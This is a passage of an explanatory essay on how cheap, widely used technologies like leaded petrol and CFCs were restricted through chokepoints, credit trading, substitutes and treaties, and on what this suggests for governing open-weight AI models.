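# How cheap, widely available technologies have been restricted, and what carries over to open-weight AI models

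## What counts as a cheap technology and as a restriction

Governments have banned or limited many products that almost anyone could afford. Leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and several highly toxic pesticides were sold cheaply and in large quantities before laws and treaties cut them back. Consumer drones are now subject to aviation rules and software limits. Amateur biologists follow codes of conduct, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Some of these restrictions have worked far better than others, and all have had some leakage, meaning production, trade or use that continues despite the rule. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, because some developers publish capable models as files that anyone can copy.

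The AI model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell only hosted access, so they can refuse a request or close an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Users can change how it behaves by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model and costs very little compared with the original training.

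### The "too cheap to restrict" argument

A common argument holds that nobody can restrict a technology like this. In steps, it runs:

1. Anyone can obtain the technology cheaply.
2. Restricting it requires controlling everyone who can obtain it.
3. Nobody can control that many people.
4. So nobody can restrict it.

The closest scholarly statement comes from *Differential Technology Development* by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. He surveyed bans on everything from margarine to nuclear weapons and concluded that they tend to fail when a technology is "lightweight", meaning that people can develop it in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Bans are even more likely to fail when incentives are strong and many parties are interested. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, writes in *The Coming Wave* that for technologies as general as AI, "proliferation is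 the default". The opinion essay *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that regulating algorithms means threatening to arrest people for putting papers or code online, which it considers neither legally nor politically feasible.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Sandberg's example is recreational drugs, which are still widely produced and used despite decades of global effort by states against both supply and demand. Premise 1 is often true of buying a technology but much less often true of making it. The historical cases bear mainly on premise 2. For example, anyone in the United States with a browser could reach online gambling sites. A 2006 law stopped US banks and card companies from processing payments to these sites, but it did not outlaw online gambling and left gamblers alone. According to Sandberg, gamblers could still get around the law, but it prevented the growth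 of a market aimed at Americans.

Premise 2 also depends on what "restrict" means. If it means stopping every use, the premise is close to true by definition, but the conclusion is then only that nobody can stop every use, which is also true of burglary. If it means reducing use or harm by a worthwhile amount, one good counterexample refutes the premise. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) called it a bad mental habit to treat a rule as worthless because it won't obstruct every dangerous project, though she acknowledged that she might be describing other people's thinking unfairly.

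For some technologies, however, only the strict meaning matters. Leaded petrol did cumulative harm, which grows with total use, so removing nine-tenths of the lead removed most of the damage. With single-act harm, which one user can cause in full by one act, the remaining tenth may matter most. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, raised this as a reason for pessimism in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), later retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He wrote that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one. But if a single powerful AI system could pose a global risk, controls as good as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

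When premise 2 fails, it is because the restriction works on something other than each individual user. A chokepoint is a step in supply that few actors control and most users depend on. A substitute is another product or practice that gives users most of what the restricted one gave them, so fewer of them look for a way around the rule. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that a community upholds without legal force. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused, which gives makers and sellers a reason to hold back even before anyone inspects them. A built-in control is a limit that designers put into the product itself, such as software that keeps a drone out of an airport.

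### Four costs under one word

Entry cost is what a newcomer must spend to make, obtain or use a technology. "Cheap" can refer to the cost of making the first unit, making more units, buying one or using one, and these costs can differ enormously. The rankings below are rough, since prices vary by country and year.

| Technology | Making the first unit | Making further units | Buying | Using | Makers |
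|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead additives for petrol | High: a hazardous chemical plant | Low | Low | Low for anyone with a car | A handful |
| CFC refrigerants | High: a chemical plant | Low | Low | Low for anyone with a refrigerator | Few |
| Pesticides | High for a new compound, moderate for a copy of an old one | Low | Low | Low | Few inventors, many copiers |
| Consumer drones | Moderate: hobbyists can build from parts | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low | Few large brands, many hobbyists |
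| Home biology kits | Low to moderate | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate: some skill needed | Many kit sellers, fewer DNA suppliers |
| Open-weight AI models | Very high for the most capable | Almost nothing: copying a file | Free | A laptop for small models, costly servers for the largest | Few trainers; any holder of the file can copy it |

Every technology in the table is fairly cheap to buy. The most important difference is who can produce more of it. Every tonne of lead additive has to be made in a chemical plant, so the number of plants always limits the number of suppliers. Training a leading AI model also takes resources that few organisations have, but once the weights are released, anyone with the file can supply perfect copies. The number of makers therefore matters much more for petrol additives than for weights already in circulation.

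A technology that newcomers can easily develop may still be controllable. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, rated four technologies on several characteristics, including whether newcomers faced high barriers to developing them and whether they involved physical assets that somebody could control. Nuclear technology had both high barriers and controllable assets, while encryption products had neither. Genetic engineering had low barriers but controllable assets, because the work nearly always needs cell cultures or human subjects, which laws already govern. Based on the encryption case, Vermeer cautioned policymakers against relying substantially on any mechanism that controls the distribution of software or model weights.

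Entry costs also change over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies largely on the complex and centralised manufacture of AI chips to make monitoring them possible, and it warns that better algorithms could sharply reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that researchers keep publishing ways to train models efficiently across scattered machines. Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so governments may discover the threshold only after passing it.

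### Restriction, delay, failure and abandonment

A restriction is any rule or practice that stops, limits or sets conditions on making, selling, having or using a technology. The definition is deliberately wide and covers treaties, licences, limits in a drone's software and a supplier's practice of refusing suspicious orders. It excludes several outcomes that can look like restrictions.

A delay counts as a restriction only if a rule causes it. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas attributes the wait to nobody having noticed the opportunity (*Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). No rule prevented its earlier invention. A moratorium does count as a restriction, though unlike a ban it is meant to be temporary. Temporary rules can be useful in their own right. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a decision-maker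 who can learn about a technology by using it, which is risky because the technology is irreversible, or by waiting, which is unattractive because people are impatient. Adopting the technology slowly preserves the option of stopping later if there is bad news.

Commercial failure means a product could not find enough buyers at a price that covered its cost. It can be hard to distinguish from restriction. According to Korzekwa, safety oversight multiplied the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States by ten. With fewer plants being built, builders got less practice, and costs never fell as they usually do with a new technology. Reactors lost to cheaper sources of power in many markets, but regulation had helped make reactors expensive.

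Abandonment is a developer's decision to drop its own project, and it binds nobody else. A Soviet committee gave up OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, for reasons unrelated to protecting the public. One of Maas's cases fits no category well. Inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so the technology was held back without any actual restriction.

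### When a restriction has succeeded

A restriction's success can be measured by how far the harm fell, how much use remains, and whether the restriction lasted or had to be reversed. These measures are more useful than complete elimination, because even successful restrictions leave gaps. Sandberg wrote of his whole collection, successes included, that "None of the bans have been watertight."

These measures can give different results. According to Vermeer, US export controls on encryption, which lasted into the 1990s, very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users still obtained it, and they may have been the people who worried the security agencies most. Use therefore fell with little sign that the controls reduced the harm they were meant to prevent. The controls also left behind deliberately weak "export-grade" standards that caused security flaws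 for decades, and the government dismantled most of the regime within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Canada's ban on margarine, adopted in 1886 largely at the urging of the dairy industry and dropped in 1949, did worse by the third measure.

The three measures don't show whether a restriction was wise. Medical ethics boards have effectively restricted human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, keeping the trials rare for half a century. This may have been a harmful mistake. Korzekwa estimates that such trials might have brought forward Covid vaccine deployment by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives.

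### What earlier surveys found

Maas assembled the largest collection of cases. In an online comment, he described a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, with his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to AI. He said that many of the cases needed much further analysis. In his essay, he concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from rational self-interest. Past developers often held back from technologies that took long to build and earned nothing along the way, that a single institution owned, or that the public disliked. Maas was cautious about AI because he found these features absent or weaker there.

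AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower scope: it looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. By October 2023, the project's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the climate), nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. CFCs were among the "plausible cases" that AI Impacts had not yet investigated. Korzekwa concluded from the three investigated cases that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation backs them, and that scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development.

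Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering as analogues for AI mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance. He found that successful governance depended on physical assets, consensus about norms, and cooperation between public and private bodies. For AI that is dangerous and cheap to develop, he thought the genetic engineering model was more promising than aggressive controls.

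Neither Vermeer's four cases nor the three from AI Impacts include a mass-market chemical or gadget, but Harrison (2023) examined CFCs as one of six cases in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. He estimated that protest raised the probability of the national bans of the late 1970s by 5 to 25 percentage points, and that of the stricter international rules from 1990 by 1 to 10 points. These are one person's estimates after a few hours of reading on each case, and they concern the effect of protest rather than the feasibility of the bans.

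More recent work has mostly used history to think about AI and added few new cases. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (2025), Lempert, Welburn and colleagues used historical examples in a scenario workshop and described the result as an initial exploration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for the ability to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, concedes that no past case is a perfect match. Analogous technologies often had modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful well before its development would have to stop.

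### The selection problem

That concession points to a weakness in all these collections, which is that anyone looking for restraint will find it, and some of the examples will be technologies that were not worth having. Maas, for example, listed the early electric car, which he said lost ground in the United States because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this deeply implausible and suggested instead that batteries could not compete until lithium-ion cells improved, which they did several-fold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Sandberg had similar doubts about his own examples of success, suggesting that bans on human reproductive cloning held simply because hardly anyone wanted it. Korzekwa thought the biggest reason to doubt his three cases was that much of the forgone value would have gone to society at large, so it is unclear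 how strongly any one company or government was tempted.

The pessimists' examples also have problems. Suleyman cites the Ottoman Empire's long resistance to the printing press as restraint that eventually collapsed, but Sandberg reports that there is little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban. Harrison objects to comparing AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, because individual tinkerers developed those technologies, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI. This objection is reasonable when applied to the companies that train AI models but weaker when applied to the many people who can download the models.

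Maas had anticipated the objection that abandoned technologies were simply unprofitable. He accepted that in some cases developers stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others they stopped because of infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few because of public pressure, treaty commitments or concern about risk. He also argued that people underestimate how often technologies are held back, because they remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control but pay little attention to machines that nobody built, and later assume those machines could never have worked.

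Both biases are probably real, but nobody has measured either, so the surveys can't show how often restriction succeeds. Still, one well-documented case of successfully restricting a cheap product that people wanted is enough to refute premise 2. Leaded petrol and CFCs are better candidates than the electric car, because customers were buying both in enormous quantities when the restrictions began. It is still unclear whether the rules drove them out or a better product was about to do so anyway.

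## Chokepoints: leaded petrol

By the 1970s almost all the petrol sold in the world contained lead, and hundreds of millions of drivers burned it. Governments ended this by regulating the companies that built cars and refined petrol. They did very little policing of drivers, who bought whatever petrol was on sale.

### What counts as a chokepoint

A step in supply is a chokepoint when few parties control it, many users depend on it, and getting around it would take more time or money than most users, or a newcomer hoping to supply them, would spend. "Few" means few enough that a government can identify and deal with each one. Users can depend on the step without having heard of it. All three conditions are matters of degree.

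A chokepoint exists where users depend on suppliers that others can't quickly replace, even if no single firm dominates the market. In the mid-1980s the United States had about 250 refineries, none of which supplied more than a small part of the country's petrol, but drivers depended on them as a group and nobody could build one at home. A dominant firm can be easier to replace. If a bakery chain that sold nine-tenths of a town's bread closed, other people with ovens would be selling loaves within weeks. A useful test for a chokepoint is how much use of a technology would continue two years after all the suppliers stopped at once. For leaded petrol the answer is almost none, because petrol burns and stocks run out, whereas copies of an AI model are never used up.

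Leaded petrol passed through two chokepoints, the plants that made the additive tetraethyl lead (TEL) and the refineries that blended it into petrol. TEL is a poisonous liquid that raises petrol's octane rating, a measure of how well the fuel resists igniting too early. Early ignition wastes power and can damage the engine. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that lead raised octane more cheaply than alternatives such as ethanol. Making TEL takes a specialised and dangerous chemical plant, and in the 1970s four companies supplied the whole US market.

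### The decision to carry on in the 1920s

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead (TEL) stopped engine knock, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a TEL plant in New Jersey, and workers died at two other sites around the same time. Several cities and states banned the fuel. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference, and the Ethyl Corporation, then the only seller of TEL, suspended sales.

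Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the public would absorb lead so gradually that nobody would notice until the poisoning was widespread. A committee of experts spent some months examining about 250 drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. It recommended that the government keep studying the question, but the government did not, and sales resumed that year.

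A ban would have been easy to enforce at this point, since one company had just taken leaded petrol off the US market for about a year. But evidence was hard to get, because the committee had only a few months to look for harm that small doses might take many years to cause. Newell and Rogers attribute the use of lead partly to ignorance of its dangers. This is fair for low doses, but everyone at the conference knew that TEL had killed workers.

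### Unleaded petrol for new cars

The first effective US rules came half a century later and were originally meant to protect catalytic converters, the devices in a car's exhaust that turn carbon monoxide, unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the converters, and carmakers needed them to meet the emission limits that followed from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore had to make sure that drivers could buy unleaded petrol.

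From July 1974, all but the smallest retailers had to sell unleaded petrol. Catalytic converters became mandatory from the 1975 model year, and cars fitted with them had to have filler inlets that accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps. Leaded petrol was about seven cents a gallon cheaper, so some drivers got around the inlets and ruined their converters. But demand for leaded petrol fell as old cars were scrapped.

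### The US phase-down and lead credits

The EPA also limited how much lead refineries could use. It delayed the first limits until 1979, and by then evidence was growing that lead in the air lowered children's IQ and raised adults' blood pressure.

| From | US rule on lead in motor petrol |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | Large refineries: 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol (0.8 grams in the first year for those making more unleaded) |
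| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol; refineries may trade credits |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1988 | 0.1 grams, with no more use of traded or saved credits |
| January 1996 | Lead additives banned |

The 1979 limit applied to a refinery's whole output, so a refinery could meet it by making more unleaded petrol without reducing the lead in its leaded petrol. Small refineries had much looser limits, up to 2.65 grams for the smallest.

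In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, which had promised businesses relief from regulation, considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. Additive makers argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead use was already declining, and small refineries said they could not comply in time. Most of the refining industry initially supported relaxing the limits too. But several large refiners had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and they realised that scrapping the limits would help competitors that had not. New health evidence arrived in 1982, and the EPA tightened the limits instead, while letting refineries trade lead allowances. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the politics behind the scheme, argues that the savings from trading mattered most because they made agreement possible.

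A credit was the right to put one gram of lead into petrol. Suppose that two refineries make leaded petrol under the limit of 1.1 grams:

| | Leaded petrol made in the quarter | Lead allowed | Lead used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery A | 100 million gallons | 110 million g | 90 million g | 20 million g under |
| Refinery B | 50 million gallons | 55 million g | 75 million g | 20 million g over |
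| Together | 150 million gallons | 165 million g | 165 million g | 0 |

Refinery A sells refinery B 20 million credits. Credits cost less than a cent each at this stage, and at an assumed price of 0.8 cents, B pays A $160,000. If removing the extra lead cost A 0.4 cents a gram, or $80,000, and would have cost B 1.5 cents a gram, or $300,000, then A gains $80,000 and B saves $140,000. Together the two refineries use as much lead as they would have if each had met the limit alone, but they spend $220,000 less.

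During 1985 refineries could also bank credits for later use. They banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the EPA's highest forecast of 9.1 billion, and used them to ease the drop to 0.1 grams. Trading grew from about 7% of all lead in the third quarter of 1983 to over half in the second quarter of 1987. The EPA kept no full record of prices, so the savings are estimates. Newell and Rogers put them at hundreds of millions of dollars compared with a uniform limit, including more than $225 million from banking.

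The small number of additive makers also made enforcement easier, because the EPA could compare a refinery's reported lead use with the makers' sales figures. The EPA found petrol output harder to check, and refineries were caught misreporting it more often than their lead use. They had an incentive to overstate output because their lead allowance grew with every gallon they claimed to have made.

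The EPA made enforcement harder by defining "refinery" very broadly. Large service stations found they could add alcohol to leaded petrol, which lowered the lead content per gallon, and sell the difference as credits. By early 1986 about 600 of these blenders were reporting trades, more than twice the number of traditional refineries. Their reports were full of errors, and false credits could be traded several times before anyone detected them. By the end of 1986 the EPA had issued 71 notices of violation with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. After it began auditing suspect firms, it issued 17 notices in 1987 with proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

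### How much the rules achieved

The additive makers were partly right that lead was disappearing anyway. Newell and Rogers report that the limits on refineries accounted for about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded petrol. But the new cars needed it because of the rules on exhaust. The market alone would not have removed lead as quickly, since lead was still the cheapest way to raise octane.

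Leaded petrol was not much cheaper than unleaded, though. The EPA put the real difference in cost at under two cents a gallon. Refineries replaced the lost octane by using other additives and processing the petrol differently. The EPA forecast that the 0.1-gram limit on lead would cost $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion, mostly from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men.

Blood tests provide direct evidence of the effect. In the US national health survey, the average amount of lead in people's blood was 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 and 2.8 in 1988–91, a fall of 78%. Between 1976 and 1980 alone, the average fell by more than a third, closely following the amount of lead used in petrol. Food companies were also phasing out lead solder in cans during these years, so petrol does not explain the whole decline.

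### The rest of the world

In 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles with governments, companies and civil society groups. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries were still using leaded petrol at the time, and the campaign helped 86 of them give it up. The partnership offered technical help, invested in refinery upgrades and ran publicity campaigns, but it had no power to ban anything. Ghana's environment minister recalled that public blood tests showing high levels of lead had strengthened his country's resolve.

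Sub-Saharan Africa had switched to unleaded petrol by 2006, and Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* dates the change in the Asia-Pacific region to 2007. A few countries kept using leaded petrol much longer, including North Korea, Myanmar, Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. Algeria was the last to stop. Its energy ministry announced the end in June 2021 and expected the national oil company to keep selling leaded petrol until December, but stocks ran out in July. UNEP cites an estimate that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, though this is much less certain than the fall in blood lead that the US survey measured.

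### When the owner of the chokepoint resists

During these last two decades, the supply of TEL was extremely concentrated. Lord Justice Fulford recorded in *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (2014) that by 2001 the only major manufacturer was Innospec, a chemical company with a plant at Ellesmere Port in north-west England. Britain had banned leaded petrol at home by 2000 but still allowed TEL to be exported. It could have stopped most of the world's supply by banning exports from that plant.

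Innospec had a strong incentive to keep its remaining customers. Over the period that the court examined, it sold just over $170 million of TEL to Indonesia through an agent and paid the agent $11.7 million in commissions, an unknown part of which went on bribes. The recipients included officials at Pertamina, the state oil company. *Innospec Ltd*, a case summary by the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency that prosecuted the company, reports that one former Pertamina director took $190,000. Innospec's executives also bribed officials in Iraq. Chemistry World's *Three jailed over corruption to prolong sales of fuel additives* reports that some of these bribes were meant to secure bad assessments of competing products, such as an additive based on manganese. Regulation is easier when supply is concentrated, but when buying is concentrated too, a supplier has to bribe only a few people.

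Innospec pleaded guilty in 2010 to corrupting Indonesian officials. Two former executives later admitted corruption conspiracies covering Indonesia and Iraq, and in 2014 a jury convicted two more over the Indonesian contracts for tetraethyl lead. Three of the four went to prison. One of them, the former chief executive Dennis Kerrison, accepted that there had been corrupt payments but said he had not known of them at the time. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction and cut his sentence from four years to three. The cases did not establish how much longer Indonesia or Iraq used leaded petrol because of the bribes.

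British and US authorities split about $40 million in penalties from Innospec, with $12.7 million going to Britain, according to FCPA Professor (2010), a blog on foreign bribery law. The sentencing judge called the British fine "wholly inadequate" but did not want to bankrupt the company and hurt innocent employees, according to The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes*.

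The additive remained very profitable. Innospec promised to stop selling it for cars by the end of 2012, then 2013, then 2014, according to *British company still exporting dangerous lead petrol*, an investigation by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit. In 2017 the company's octane additives division had one customer left, which Unearthed identified as Algeria. Innospec (2018) reported that the division had sales of $59.1 million that year and an operating income of $26.7 million. Its sales were less than 5% of the group's, but its operating income was equal to about a fifth of the group's. Eighteen months of such profits would have covered the whole 2010 settlement.

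Innospec closed the division in June 2020. It had told Unearthed that it would phase out TEL as its customers converted, which fits the record. Governments ended leaded petrol for cars country by country, by changing what refineries bought, and Innospec stopped when it ran out of buyers.

### Why it took almost a century

The New Jersey workers died in 1924, but US petrol stations did not have to offer unleaded petrol until fifty years later. Leaded petrol stayed on sale elsewhere for another 47 years, until Algeria's petrol stations stopped selling it in 2021.

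Supply was concentrated throughout the first fifty years, so the delay in restricting leaded petrol had little to do with enforcement. The additive industry paid for much of the research on lead and health, and nobody had good measurements of what low doses did to children. Before 1970, no US agency had clear authority to remove an additive from petrol on public health grounds.

After 1974 the obstacles were more practical. Cars last for many years, and refineries needed new equipment. The EPA calculated in 1985 that a complete ban would be worth its cost, but held off because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valves. There was also no treaty on leaded petrol like the one that later covered CFCs, so each government decided separately. Innospec's bribery probably added to the delay in Indonesia and Iraq, but it can't explain why more than a hundred countries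 were still using lead in 2002. Sub-Saharan Africa completed its switch within four years of the partnership's launch, which suggests that much of the earlier delay there was due to a lack of attention and technical help.

### Leaded aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol. The United States has about 175,000 active aircraft of this kind, and in 2023 they burned about 180 million gallons of a fuel called 100LL, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). "LL" stands for "low lead", but a gallon can contain about 2.1 grams of lead, roughly twenty times the limit that applied to leaded petrol for US cars from 1986.

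The chokepoint for aviation fuel is even narrower than it was for cars. A single company supplies TEL to the US market, and Innospec wrote in company filings that it believed it was the world's only producer of TEL for aviation (O'Brien, *TEL-related extracts from Innospec Quarterly Report*). Yet US law currently protects the fuel. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to work towards eliminating leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska, but also to stop airports from restricting 100LL before then unless a suitable replacement becomes available.

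Congress was cautious because some engines depend on the octane that lead provides. Lower-octane unleaded fuels already suit most low-performance engines, but high-performance engines could knock, and engine failure is far more dangerous in the air than on a road. The FAA has concluded that a "drop-in" replacement, one that meets the existing 100LL specification, is not feasible. Every aircraft will need at least a new fuel label, a handbook supplement and a logbook entry, and some will need modifications.

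Three companies or partnerships are developing high-octane alternatives. G100UL is the furthest along. The FAA has approved it for all spark-ignition piston engines on its register and nearly all the aircraft, but in summer 2026 only four airports sold it. Some users have reported damaged paint, swollen seals and degraded tank sealant, and the FAA considers the cause of the sealant problem hard to determine. The second fuel, Swift Fuels' 100R, was not yet approved for high-performance engines that rely on the knock protection of 100LL, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service. The third, UL100, was still in testing. None of the developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so a pilot who needs to refuel could land at an airport that sells only a rival fuel.

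People disagree about whether the replacement is missing or just not trusted yet. The approvals for G100UL suggest a workable fuel exists, and the environmental law group Earthjustice complained that the FAA's draft plan ignored the real-world effects of delay. But the reports of damage give owners and airports a reason to hesitate. Offering an alternative has also not been enough to displace 100LL. Walsh (2026), in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, reported that one airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years while also offering an unleaded one.

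The 2030 date may slip. The FAA will not have a detailed national schedule until late 2027. In 2026 it still had no measurable standard for when unleaded fuel would be available enough to withdraw 100LL (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*). The pilots' association AOPA reported that the FAA's outgoing deputy administrator had suggested the transition could run past 2030. In November 2026 federal investigators were still asking Alaskan pilots about fuel supply and costs (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas*).

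Regulators could restrict the supply of lead for cars because refineries had other ways to raise octane and new cars ran well without it. In aviation, the same concentration of supply worries the FAA, because the sole supplier has indicated that it will eventually stop making tetraethyl lead (TEL) and the agency is wary of relying on sources such as China. The FAA plans to coordinate with the supplier so that TEL doesn't run out before the transition to unleaded fuel is complete.

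## Substitutes: chlorofluorocarbons

Leaded aviation fuel has outlasted leaded petrol for cars mainly because pilots lack a replacement they trust. CFCs raised the same problem on a much larger scale. In the mid-1970s they cooled refrigerators, propelled deodorant out of spray cans, filled the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. Several of these uses had no comparable substitute on sale at a similar price. Even so, industrial countries agreed to end almost all production by 1996.

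### What CFCs did and why they were cheap

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs don't burn or corrode metal, and they are not toxic in normal use. Some boil well below room temperature, which makes them good refrigerants. The liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the refrigerator, then releases that heat outside as a compressor helps turn it back into liquid. The discovery, like tetraethyl lead, came from General Motors, and CFCs went on sale in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable.

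The original CFC patents expired in the 1940s, and by the 1970s large plants were making the gases at low cost as a bulk commodity. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the chemical company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. With so few large producers, governments could control the supply by regulating them, much as they could with lead additives. But closing the plants with no substitute for CFCs would have left shops and hospitals without refrigeration.

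The stability that made CFCs safe to handle also made them dangerous in the atmosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. The basic reaction runs in a loop:

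1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which has three. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again.
4. The same chlorine atom attacks another ozone molecule.

Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. As with leaded petrol, the harm is cumulative, so a ban can bring most of its benefit even if some people evade it.

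### What makes something a substitute

A replacement for a restricted product can be judged by what it gives the user, what it costs and who profits from it. Who profits matters because companies have a reason to support the restriction if they expect to sell the replacement, and to fight it if they expect to lose their customers.

For cooling, chemists looked for molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which does none. Other users eventually managed without this family of chemicals altogether:

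| Use | Main replacements | Cost to the user | Who profited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Hydrocarbon gases, pump sprays, roll-ons | Converting the filling plant, then cheap propellant | Mostly firms other than the CFC makers |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaners, plant-derived solvents, processes that need no cleaning | Redesigning the production line | Electronics firms and new suppliers |
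| Most refrigeration and air conditioning | HCFCs, then HFCs | Dearer refrigerant and new equipment | The large CFC makers |
| Household refrigerators in Germany | Hydrocarbons | New designs for a flammable refrigerant | Firms other than the CFC makers |

### The consumer turn against aerosols

Companies and governments moved away from CFCs in spray cans first. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other consumer brands did the same, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal ban. Oregon banned CFC aerosols and New York required warning labels. The federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries passed similar rules. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact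 sheet from an environmental policy institute, traces the whole phase-out of CFCs back to boycotts of CFC aerosols.

Shoppers could easily give up CFC aerosols because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. The boycotts did much less to change uses where CFCs were harder to replace. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in aerosol use. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that patents on chemical substitutes for CFCs stayed low through the aerosol bans and did not rise sharply until after 1987.

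The aerosol ban also left American producers with too much capacity, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. European governments mostly rejected such bans, so European producers kept selling propellants. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that US manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market. This gave DuPont good reason to prefer international rules to American ones.

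### Why DuPont dropped its research and then changed sides

Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes research in the second half of the 1970s. Its chemists found several candidates, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the restrictions beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the plan. The threat of wider restrictions then receded, because new reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the predicted ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation.

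Producers stopped their research programmes around 1981. Dugoua reports that they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were still on sale. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline over many decades, and scientists argued about whether CFCs were responsible for the "hole". In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began checking how continued growth in CFC production would affect ozone. They found significant loss in almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict US regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted.

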